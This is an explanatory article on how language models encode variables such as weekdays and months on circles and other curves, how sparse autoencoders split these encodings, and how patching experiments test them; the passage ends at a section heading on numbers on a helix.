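# Multidimensional and dense variable encodings, and how sparse autoencoders fragment them

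## Activations, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A neural network encodes a variable, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line, as a set of vectors of internal activity. For some variables, these vectors lie on a circle or another curve that spans a plane or a space with a few more dimensions. Researchers call such an encoding multidimensional. In the standard example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week in order around a circle. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for decomposing a network's activity, describes that activity as a sum of single directions, but a circle does not fit along a single direction. Its training objective, which rests on a hypothesis about how networks store information, determines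 how it represents the circle.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Nearly all the work on this subject concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer after layer, one vector for each token. This activation vector, x, is a list of d numbers, with d in the hundreds or thousands. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither module overwrites x. Both add to it:

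x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + Attention_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(x′_ℓ)

where x′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. If one unrolls the formula, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the activation at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the modules up to that layer have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Take the token "Monday" in the prompt "Two days from Monday is". Halfway up the network, its vector may contain the identity of the word, its position in the text, the number "two" from earlier in the prompt and a good deal else, all added together.

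The d individual numbers have no special status in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would compute the same thing. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the projection v·x is how far x extends along it.

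A subspace is the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of a few directions, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two. If k perpendicular directions of length 1 form the columns of a matrix V, then Vᵀx gives the k coordinates of x within the subspace, and Px = VVᵀx is the part of x that lies in it. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions among them. Seven weekday vectors can have rank up to six after their average is subtracted. If they lie on a flat circle, their rank is two, and a single rank-two projection P preserves the whole circle.

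### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis makes two claims, which Engels and colleagues separate. The first is that every feature, meaning every component of the model's own representation, lies along a single direction. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of such features, so that only a few of the many possible ones are present on any given token. Together they give

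x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on the current input, zero most of the time. "Linear" applies only to the step from the strengths to the activation. The strengths themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text.

The hypothesis is plausible because networks consist mostly of linear maps with simple nonlinear steps in between, and Elhage and colleagues argue that a later layer can read a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Experiments also support it. Linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a single direction to an activation can shift a model's behaviour in a predictable way. Barez and colleagues take this as support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are single directions, but think known counterexamples contradict the strong version,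 in which all features are. The weekday circle bears only on the claim that features are single directions, because an activation could still be a sparse sum if some of the terms were circles.

Superposition is the further idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles, a number that grows exponentially with d. The price is interference, because reading feature i by projection also picks up some of every other feature present:

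vᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} fⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

If features are rarely present, the unwanted terms are mostly zero.

The smallest case has two features on one line. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores x = f₁ − f₂. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−x) the second, except when both are present and cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that these ReLU readings explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear reading explains 50%, however rare the features are.

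Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to store five features in two dimensions, and the arrangement it learned depended on how often the features were present. When they were present on most inputs, the model stored only the two most important, at right angles. It stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions, when each was absent from 80% of inputs, and all five, as a pentagon, when each was absent from 90%.

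Whether large language models use superposition is less certain. The usual evidence is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Shi and colleagues note that rotating a code whose feature directions are all at right angles also produces such neurons, without any superposition. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large models, which seems accurate.

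### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, a method that returns at most d components, such as principal component analysis, cannot give each feature its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a larger dictionary. It is a network of two layers, trained on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list:

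z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each entry of z belongs to one latent. Latent i has an activation zᵢ, which is never negative, and one decoder direction dᵢ of length 1. The number of latents, m, is commonly several times d and can be far larger; the biggest dictionary for GPT-4 that Shi and colleagues mention has 16 million. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

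The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, where S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The original SAEs used the sum of the activations, L1, for S(z). The number of active latents, L0, is the more obvious choice, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Using L1 is why decoder directions must have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder vector, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. L1 also causes shrinkage, which means that it pushes activations below the values that would reconstruct x best, because it penalizes their size. Most later SAEs change how training controls sparsity, as the table shows.

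| Form | How it limits activity | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Adds the sum of the activations to the loss | Varies; λ sets the level |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero | At most k |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the B·k largest values across a batch of B inputs; uses one fixed threshold after training | k on average |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent a learned threshold, with zero output below it, and penalises the count of active latents | Varies; λ sets the level |
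| Matryoshka | Selects as BatchTopK does, and trains nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild x on their own | k on average |

TopK needs no penalty term because the encoder itself limits each token to k active latents. Reported values of k are commonly between 32 and 150. This limit is the same for simple and complicated tokens, so *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a limit across the whole batch, which lets some tokens use more latents than others.

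The Matryoshka form addresses a different problem, absorption. A latent for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" already includes part of its direction. This saves one active latent, so the sparsity term rewards it. The Matryoshka form removes much of this incentive by making the early part of the dictionary reconstruct activations without the later part. Shi and colleagues cite a drop in measured absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B, with explained variance falling by two percentage points.

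In all five forms, a latent contributes a non-negative multiple of one direction. Apart from the constant b_dec, every reconstruction therefore lies in what *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes as a cone, the region one can reach by adding decoder directions and never subtracting them. A single latent covers a ray, or half a line, so even a quantity that varies along one direction needs two latents pointing opposite ways if it takes both positive and negative values. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) documents many such pairs in GPT-2 and Gemma.

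A latent is a unit of the SAE's dictionary, while a feature is something in the model that the dictionary is supposed to recover. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but the distinction is worth keeping because good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary has recovered the model's features. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, so at least some of those latents depend on the training run as well as on the model.

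### Swapping activations between runs

A circle in a plot of activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. Researchers test this by changing the activation and observing the output. The basic technique is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains step by step.

1. Run the model on "Two days from Monday is" and save the activation at the token "Monday" in some layer.
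2. Run the model on "Two days from Friday is", for which the right answer is Sunday.
3. During this second run, overwrite the activation at "Friday", in the same layer, with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the scores that the model gives to "Sunday" and "Wednesday".

If the answer changes to Wednesday, the saved vector encoded the day in a form that later layers use. The two prompts differ only in the day, so the test preserves the sentence structure and the request for a weekday. This is its advantage over ablation, which removes everything in an activation by replacing it with zeros or an average.

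The effect is usually a matter of degree. Let Δ be the score for Wednesday minus the score for Sunday. A convenient measure, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses in a study of character counting, is

(Δ_patched − Δ_Friday) / (Δ_Monday − Δ_Friday)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of changing the prompt.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap and checks the result against a prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares the network with an explicit algorithm that has named variables, and makes the matching change in both. For the weekday task, the algorithm would add two variables, the day and the number of days. Suppose the base input is "Two days from Friday is" and the source input is "Three days from Monday is". Setting only the day variable to its source value gives Monday plus two,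 so the algorithm predicts Wednesday. If the network answers Thursday instead, the patch has also copied the "three". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses it as a graded measure of how well the algorithm describes the network.

That failure is a real possibility, because the number comes before the day in the prompt and its value may already be present in the vector at "Monday". The remedy is to swap less than the whole vector. With P the projection onto a chosen subspace, the patched activation is

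x_base + P(x_source − x_base)

which takes the part inside the subspace from the source and leaves the rest of the base activation as it was. One can choose the subspace from a plot, from a group of SAE latents or by training, as distributed alignment search does (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method).

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two patching experiments: restoring an activation in a corrupted run shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it in a normal run shows that it is necessary. The results can differ. Suppose a model holds the day in two places and either is enough to produce the answer. Restoring one of them brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only corruption would wrongly conclude that the place does not matter. If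 the model needs both places, corrupting one is enough to lose the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a result holds only for the kind of prompts used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that changing the score or the corrupted input can also change the interpretation.

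### Two meanings of "dense"

The word "dense" has two senses in this literature, and Elhage and colleagues use both in the same paper. They use "dense features" for features present on most inputs and "dense codes", a term from neuroscience, for codes that spread information over many units.

In the first sense, a latent is dense if it is active on a large share of all tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one in GPT-2 small that is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger towards the end of the context. The second sense concerns how many coordinates are used. For example, a dense probe reads a property from all d coordinates, while a sparse probe may use only a few. Residual-stream activations are dense in this second sense even when the SAE's description of them is sparse, because a sum of a few directions generally has non-zero values in nearly every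 coordinate.

How many tokens a variable applies to is separate from how many dimensions its encoding uses. Position in the text has a value on every token, but a network could in principle store it along a single line. The weekday matters on only a small fraction of tokens, yet its encoding occupies a plane, and an SAE may spread it over a dozen latents that are each inactive on almost all tokens.

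## When a variable needs more than one dimension

If a network stores two unrelated quantities along two directions, its activations spread over a plane, and two single-direction features are enough to describe them. The weekday circle therefore requires a two-dimensional feature only if its two coordinates belong together, a condition that Engels and colleagues define in terms of probability.

### Reducible and irreducible features

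In their terms, a feature of dimension d_f is a function f that maps some of the possible inputs to vectors of d_f numbers. The feature is active only on those inputs. For example, a function that maps each number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on number tokens. Some inputs are more common than others, so a body of text gives the feature's values a probability distribution, which you can picture as a cloud of points that is denser around more frequent values.

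The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c divide its coordinates into two groups,

R f + c = (a, b)

so that the distribution p(a, b) has at least one of two forms:

- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). The two parts are independent, so knowing a gives no information about b.
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where 0 < w < 1 and the two terms do not overlap. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. A share w of the points therefore lies in a flat space of fewer dimensions, and the rest lie outside it.

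A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift puts it in either form. Excluding the first form rules out quantities that often occur together but describe different things, and excluding the second rules out things that never occur together.

A Gaussian cloud is separable because you can rotate it to make its coordinates independent. In two dimensions, the cloud is an ellipse, and you turn it so that its long axis lies along the first coordinate. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example from language. The coordinates of real places are only roughly separable, since land and cities cover the globe unevenly.

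Their example of a mixture is a dog's breed in a one-hot code, which gives each breed its own axis. A poodle, a beagle and a terrier then sit at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a triangle. Let a be the position along the line through the poodle and the beagle, measured from their midpoint, and let b be the distance from that line. The poodle and the beagle have b = 0, and the terrier has a = 0, so a and b are never both nonzero for the same breed.

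A circle cannot be split into independent coordinates. A point at angle θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which depend on each other, since the second must be 0 if the first is 1. Rotating the plane only adds a constant to θ, so the dependence remains. Points spread evenly around a circle are not a mixture either, because any line meets the circle in at most two points, which are a zero share of the curve.

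But the seven days of the week are seven points, and a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of them, which satisfies the mixture formula with w = 2/7. Taken literally, any set of separate points in a plane counts as a mixture under the formula. Real data are also noisy, so exact independence never occurs. For both reasons, the definition is useful only in a relaxed form.

### Two measures of reducibility

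The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one part of a feature reveals about the other. It is zero when the parts are independent, so a low value means the feature is close to separable.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single flat slice of the space:

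M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The equation v·f + c = 0 describes a line if f has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, and in general a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space. The expression on the right sets the width of a band around this hyperplane, as a fraction ε of the points' typical distance from it. A high value means the feature is close to a mixture.

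If a network places seven equally frequent weekdays at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line can pass through at most two corners, so for small ε the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29. If the network uses a one-hot code instead, the seven points span six dimensions and a hyperplane can pass through six of them, so the index is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. In a one-hot code with k values, a hyperplane can contain k − 1 of the k points. Those k − 1 points can then be split in the same way, and so on until only single directions remain.

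The separability index of the heptagon is 1.95 bits, its minimum mutual information over all rotations. At most rotations, no two corners have the same first coordinate, so this coordinate identifies the day and the mutual information is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. If the first axis runs through one corner and the centre, the other six days form three pairs, and the two days in each pair share a first coordinate. Knowing the coordinate then usually leaves two candidates, which lowers the mutual information to its minimum.

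Engels and colleagues measured a mixture index of 0.475 at ε = 0.1 and a separability index of 0.95 bits for the weekdays in GPT-2. They took the part of each activation that a group of weekday latents reconstructs and projected it onto a plane. To estimate the mutual information, they sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each of 1,000 rotations. For the mixture index, they used gradient descent to search for the best line. Both values are closer to reducible than those of the ideal heptagon. This is not very surprising, because the ideal heptagon has equally common days and one exact point per day, whereas GPT-2's points for a single day lie at varying distances from the centre.

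Neither index has a fixed cut-off. Engels and colleagues consider the weekday plane a likely irreducible feature because typical groups of latents score worse, but in their tests on artificial data they call a cloud with a mixture index of 0.26 a likely mixture. They concede that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective. One also has to read the two indices together, because a Gaussian cloud is perfectly separable but has a mixture index of 0.08 at ε = 0.1, far below the heptagon's.

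### Superposition with subspaces

With irreducible features in hand, Engels and colleagues rewrite the superposition hypothesis. The new version replaces each direction in the sum with a matrix and each strength with a vector:

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + V₃f₃(t) + …

Here t is the input and fᵢ(t) is a low-dimensional irreducible feature, which is zero when inactive. The columns of Vᵢ span the subspace that the feature occupies. For the weekdays, V would have two columns and f(t) would be the point on the circle. The other assumptions remain, but now the subspaces are almost orthogonal, meaning that |x₁·x₂| is at most some small δ for any unit vectors x₁ and x₂ from different subspaces.

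This multidimensional superposition hypothesis is stricter than the original. The original can also describe a circle as two one-dimensional features with strengths cos θ and sin θ, because it doesn't limit how closely the strengths of different features can depend on one another. The new version requires parts that depend on each other in this way to form one feature.

Bigger features take up more room. Engels and colleagues prove that a space of d dimensions can hold at least

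(1/k)·exp(C·d·δ²/k²)

such subspaces of up to k dimensions each, where C is a constant. The number still grows exponentially with d, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. Their upper bound is far higher, so nobody knows what the extra dimension really costs. If the lower bound is close to the truth, a network has a strong incentive to store each variable in as few dimensions as it can.

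### Lines, arcs and circles

A shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle is enough to locate a point, and embedding dimension 2, because it lies in a plane. The embedding dimension matters more for a sparse autoencoder, since the decoder directions that reconstruct a shape have to span this subspace. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use it as their reference point when they vary how many latents may reconstruct an artificial shape.

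Researchers often test dictionaries on such artificial shapes, because they know the right answer in advance. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) uses 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes of five kinds, places each at random in a space of 128 dimensions, and makes every sample the sum of four of them. In their standard forms, the shapes have these dimensions:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
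|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Disk | 2 | 2 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring) | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 |

Ordered quantities, such as counts, sizes and dates, are the hard case. A straight line cannot represent the cycle of the week without a jump from one end to the other. A count has two ends, so it can lie along either a straight line or an arc, which has an embedding dimension of 2 or more. Engels and colleagues review evidence for both straight and curved representations. Several teams have found single directions for latitude, longitude and years of birth and death. Hanna and colleagues found that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in GPT-2, and Yedidia found that GPT-2's vectors for position in the text form a helix. Engels and colleagues themselves found the years of the twentieth century arranged in a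 circle in GPT-2, although a century does not repeat.

The definition of reducibility handles slightly curved features badly. Suppose a network stores a quantity t, spread evenly between 0 and 1, at the point (t, κt²). The points form a straight line if κ is zero and an arc otherwise. No rotation makes the arc's coordinates independent, and no line meets it more than twice, so it is irreducible whether it bends by half its length or by a thousandth. The mixture index is also the same in both cases, because the width of its band scales with the spread of the points around the line, which shrinks with κ. In a real network, a slight bend matters only if later layers read the second coordinate, and we can't tell whether they do from the points alone.

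### Whether a circle is "non-linear"

Engels and colleagues first circulated their work in 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah took up the question in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in which he admits that his team's own earlier definition of a linear representation had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties:

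- Composition as addition: when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its vector becomes longer but keeps its direction.

A circular encoding can represent both the weekday and its intensity. Each weekday corresponds to a ray from the zero point, and moving along the ray changes only how strongly the model represents that day. Engels and colleagues saw a pattern like this in GPT-2. The largest variation within the weekday group is in intensity, and the circle grows wider as intensity increases, so the whole shape resembles a cone.

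If a network represents intensity by scaling a vector, it also can't place counts on a straight line through the origin without ambiguity. A vector twice as long could mean twice the count, or the same count represented twice as strongly. If the line misses the origin, the ambiguity disappears because each count has its own ray, but together the rays fill part of a plane. So a quantity that lies on a straight line can take up two dimensions once its intensity varies.

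Olah considers mathematical linearity by far the more important of the two claims. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods need little change. For example, a linear probe for "Tuesday" still works because Tuesday has its own ray. If features do not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a network's weights. Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction and put "One-Dimensionally Linear" in the title of their paper, published in 2025. They explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

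The change of title settled how to use the word, but not what makes a circle one feature rather than several that occur together. Anthropic's note proposes continuity as evidence. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it probably uses a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to the next day than "very early on Monday" does. Olah also suspects that networks bend such curves through more dimensions than the shape requires. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have nearly parallel vectors, and extra dimensions can move them apart, so the model may use the small components that a flat plot leaves out. He is not at all confident that any of these definitions will last.

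Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) favour the opposite answer in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that representations consist of one-dimensional "atomic" features, and that correlations between the features' strengths are enough to produce a curve or surface. They report that small sets of latents recover such shapes for dates and colour codes. They tested two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and left the residual stream of a language model to later work. The theory is compatible with the measurements of Engels and colleagues, because the separability index measures this kind of dependence between parts. A circular two-dimensional feature and a pair of one-dimensional features with strengths cos θ and sin θ give the same cloud of points, so no statistic of the cloud can distinguish them.

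### Codes that no subspace isolates

A variable encoded as a circle has a plane to itself, but variables can also share a single dimension. For example, the number 3.7 can store the digits 3 and 7. Rounding down gives the first digit, and subtracting it and multiplying the remainder by ten gives the second. Both digits lie on the same line, and only their scale distinguishes them.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code like this in gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU is an older type of network that reads a sequence token by token and carries a single state vector forward. They trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30. In the smallest ones, the state after reading is approximately

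h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

where eⱼ is the vector of the token at position j and the scales sⱼ shrink quickly from one position to the next. A given token has the same vector wherever it occurs. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes it from the state and goes on to the next. Csordás and colleagues compare the process to peeling an onion.

They tested three hypotheses by intervention. For the first two, they used distributed alignment search to look for subspaces to swap: one per position under the first hypothesis, and one per pair of neighbouring tokens under the second. For the third, they replaced a token by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled to the position. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the intended sequence.

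| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly, yet the subspace swaps almost never work on them. The scaled vector's success is weak evidence by itself, since it also works on large networks that do keep each position in its own subspace. The failed swaps are better evidence, because Csordás and colleagues checked that the search can succeed at these sizes, on a control network that does not receive its own output as input. They suggest that small networks use the magnitude code to save room. A separate direction for every token at every position would require about 300 directions in a 64-dimensional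 state, while the magnitude code needs only 30.

This code violates intensity as scaling, because shrinking a token's vector moves the token to a later position. It also falls outside the definition of reducibility, which considers only rotations and shifts. For example, the number 3.7 holds two independent digits, but it is a one-dimensional feature, so rotations and shifts cannot split it. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Csordás and colleagues found only small networks that depend on the code, and the code suits only tasks that recall items in a fixed order. They argue that large language models are also short of room, given how many features these models store, but they did not test any transformers.

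### Statistics and use

The most serious objection to the definition of irreducibility is that it concerns only how activations are distributed. Engels and colleagues list this as a limitation, describing their definitions as "purely statistical and not intervention based".

The same feature can therefore be separable on one set of texts and look irreducible on another, even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model encodes latitude and longitude along two perpendicular directions. The two coordinates are roughly independent across place names from all over the world, so the feature is separable. But in texts about ports around the Black Sea, they trace a ring, and the feature looks irreducible.

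A curve can also have no causal role in the model's answers, as Hanna and colleagues found for the U-shape formed by the numbers from 0 to 100.

Engels and colleagues considered a definition that avoids both problems. Take a set of prompts for one task and a projection P onto a subspace. Let M be the part of the model that comes after the activation, and let h read off the answer. The subspace is a "representation space" if, for every pair of prompts j and j′,

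h(M((I − P)x_j + P x_j′)) = h(M(x_j′))

In words, swapping in only this subspace from prompt j′ makes the model give the answer to prompt j′. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest subspace that passes this test has more than one dimension. They chose not to use this as their main definition because it requires choosing a set of prompts, while the statistical definition lets them search activations without deciding beforehand what to look for.

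Under the alternative, the number of dimensions also depends on the task. A model could tell whether a day falls on the weekend by reading the weekday circle along a single direction, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line separates them from the other five days. Adding a number of days to any given day needs both dimensions, because the model has to move around the whole circle. Engels and colleagues did run interventions for this task, moving the point on the circle to another day and replacing the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect on the answer scores as replacing the whole activation.

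## Circles, helices and curves that models compute with

Moving the point on the weekday circle changes a model's answer, but the strength of this evidence depends on the details of the intervention. Engels and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They combined the seven days with durations of one to seven days (49 prompts) and the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months (144 prompts). They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

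| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 can't do either task, although its activations contain both circles. It scores about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. Mistral and Llama can do the tasks in words but fail when the same problems are written as modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

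### Moving the point on the circle

The intervention on Mistral and Llama has four steps.

1. Collect the activations at the day token in one layer for all prompts, and keep their five largest principal components.
2. Fit a linear map, the circular probe, from these five coordinates to two, so that day number α lands as close as possible to (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
3. Choose another day, take its ideal point on the circle and map it back into the activation space. Set everything outside this plane to its average over all prompts.
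4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the score of the old answer with that of the answer for the new day.

The circle for months has twelve points. Trying each of the six other weekdays or eleven other months on every prompt gives 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

This intervention inserts only the position of a labelled day on an ideal circle, so its success in early layers is stronger evidence than success with ordinary patching. The effect disappears around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

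Patching the circle also usually worked better than patching all five principal components, even though the five contain the circle's two dimensions. The five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, so the old day could still influence the answer from there, while the circle patch replaced the rest with its average.

The probe's fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven points in arbitrary positions span six dimensions after centring, so a linear map from five of those dimensions would on average reproduce five sixths of a circle's variance, even if the model stored the days in no order. For twelve months, the share is only five elevenths. The plots are better evidence, because the two directions of largest variance, which Engels and colleagues computed without using the labels, already show a ring at many layers. A plane they found by clustering SAE latents also worked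 almost as well as the five components.

In a further test on layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the point at 100 different angles and at distances from the centre between 0 and 2 (the normal circle has radius 1). They concluded from the pattern of top-scoring answers that the angle encodes the day. Their plots of "very early" and "very late" days come from layer 30 and involve no intervention, so the plots show that the encoding is continuous but don't show that the model uses the positions between days.

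In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the output words changed smoothly, as they did when the model described a temperature or named a colour from its numerical code. This shows that the encodings influence the output, but it is weaker evidence about their shape. A network is a continuous function, so its probabilities change smoothly along any path, including one between two unrelated directions. It would be stronger evidence if Tuesday became the most likely answer halfway from Monday to Wednesday.

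These interventions show that a plane containing the circle is enough for the model to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. They don't show how the model then computes the answer. It could add two days by rotating the point two sevenths of the way around the circle, or it could use the point only to identify the day and do the arithmetic in another representation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation. The claim that the model rotates the circle is higher on this scale than the claim that the plane matters.

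### Why circles appear without a task

GPT-2's unused circles suggest that a model can acquire the shape without needing it for arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shape to a pattern in text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and hardly on which months they are, a property the paper calls translation symmetry.

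They start with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from counts of which words occur together. For words i and j, let

M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_ij is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. Such models learn the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If M_ij depends only on the distance between months i and j around the year, every row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table like this are sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year. They come in pairs with the same eigenvalue, and the pair with one cycle gives month j the coordinates

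(cos 2πj/12, sin 2πj/12)

which is a circle.

The waves with more cycles add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time. In the limit of many points, the wave with n cycles then has the amplitude

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²) )

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The variance of the second wave, as a share of the first, is (1 + π²σ²)/(1 + 4π²σ²). This is never less than a quarter, whatever σ is, so the theory predicts that a perfectly flat circle is only an approximation. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, saw something like this in Mistral 7B. The weekdays and months that look circular in two principal components also weave up and down in the third.

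The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence naming two months from the training text. They argue that the time of year affects how often many other words occur, and that co-occurrence with these words gives the months their circular arrangement. The shapes they predict also match those in the internal activations of large language models.

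The same argument covers other shapes. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, gives waves on an interval and therefore an open, rippled curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof from shifts to general groups of symmetries. The months are the cyclic case, and objects in the night sky should lie on a sphere, as other researchers had found in language models.

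Modell and colleagues approach the question from the side of meaning. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates, and assume that the values correspond continuously and one to one to vectors of length 1. The vectors must then have the same topology as the values, so a cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends. They further assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Since g(0) = 1, two nearby vectors u and u′ satisfy

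‖u − u′‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the length in the concept. Straight-line distances between points on the curve can still be misleading.

For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days apart. Years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were too far apart for distance along the curve to match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the logarithm needs testing on another model before one can trust it.

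These theories explain why a circle is likely to appear. They also make the circle weaker evidence of an algorithm, because a word-embedding model has the same circle even though it doesn't compute dates.

### Numbers on a helix

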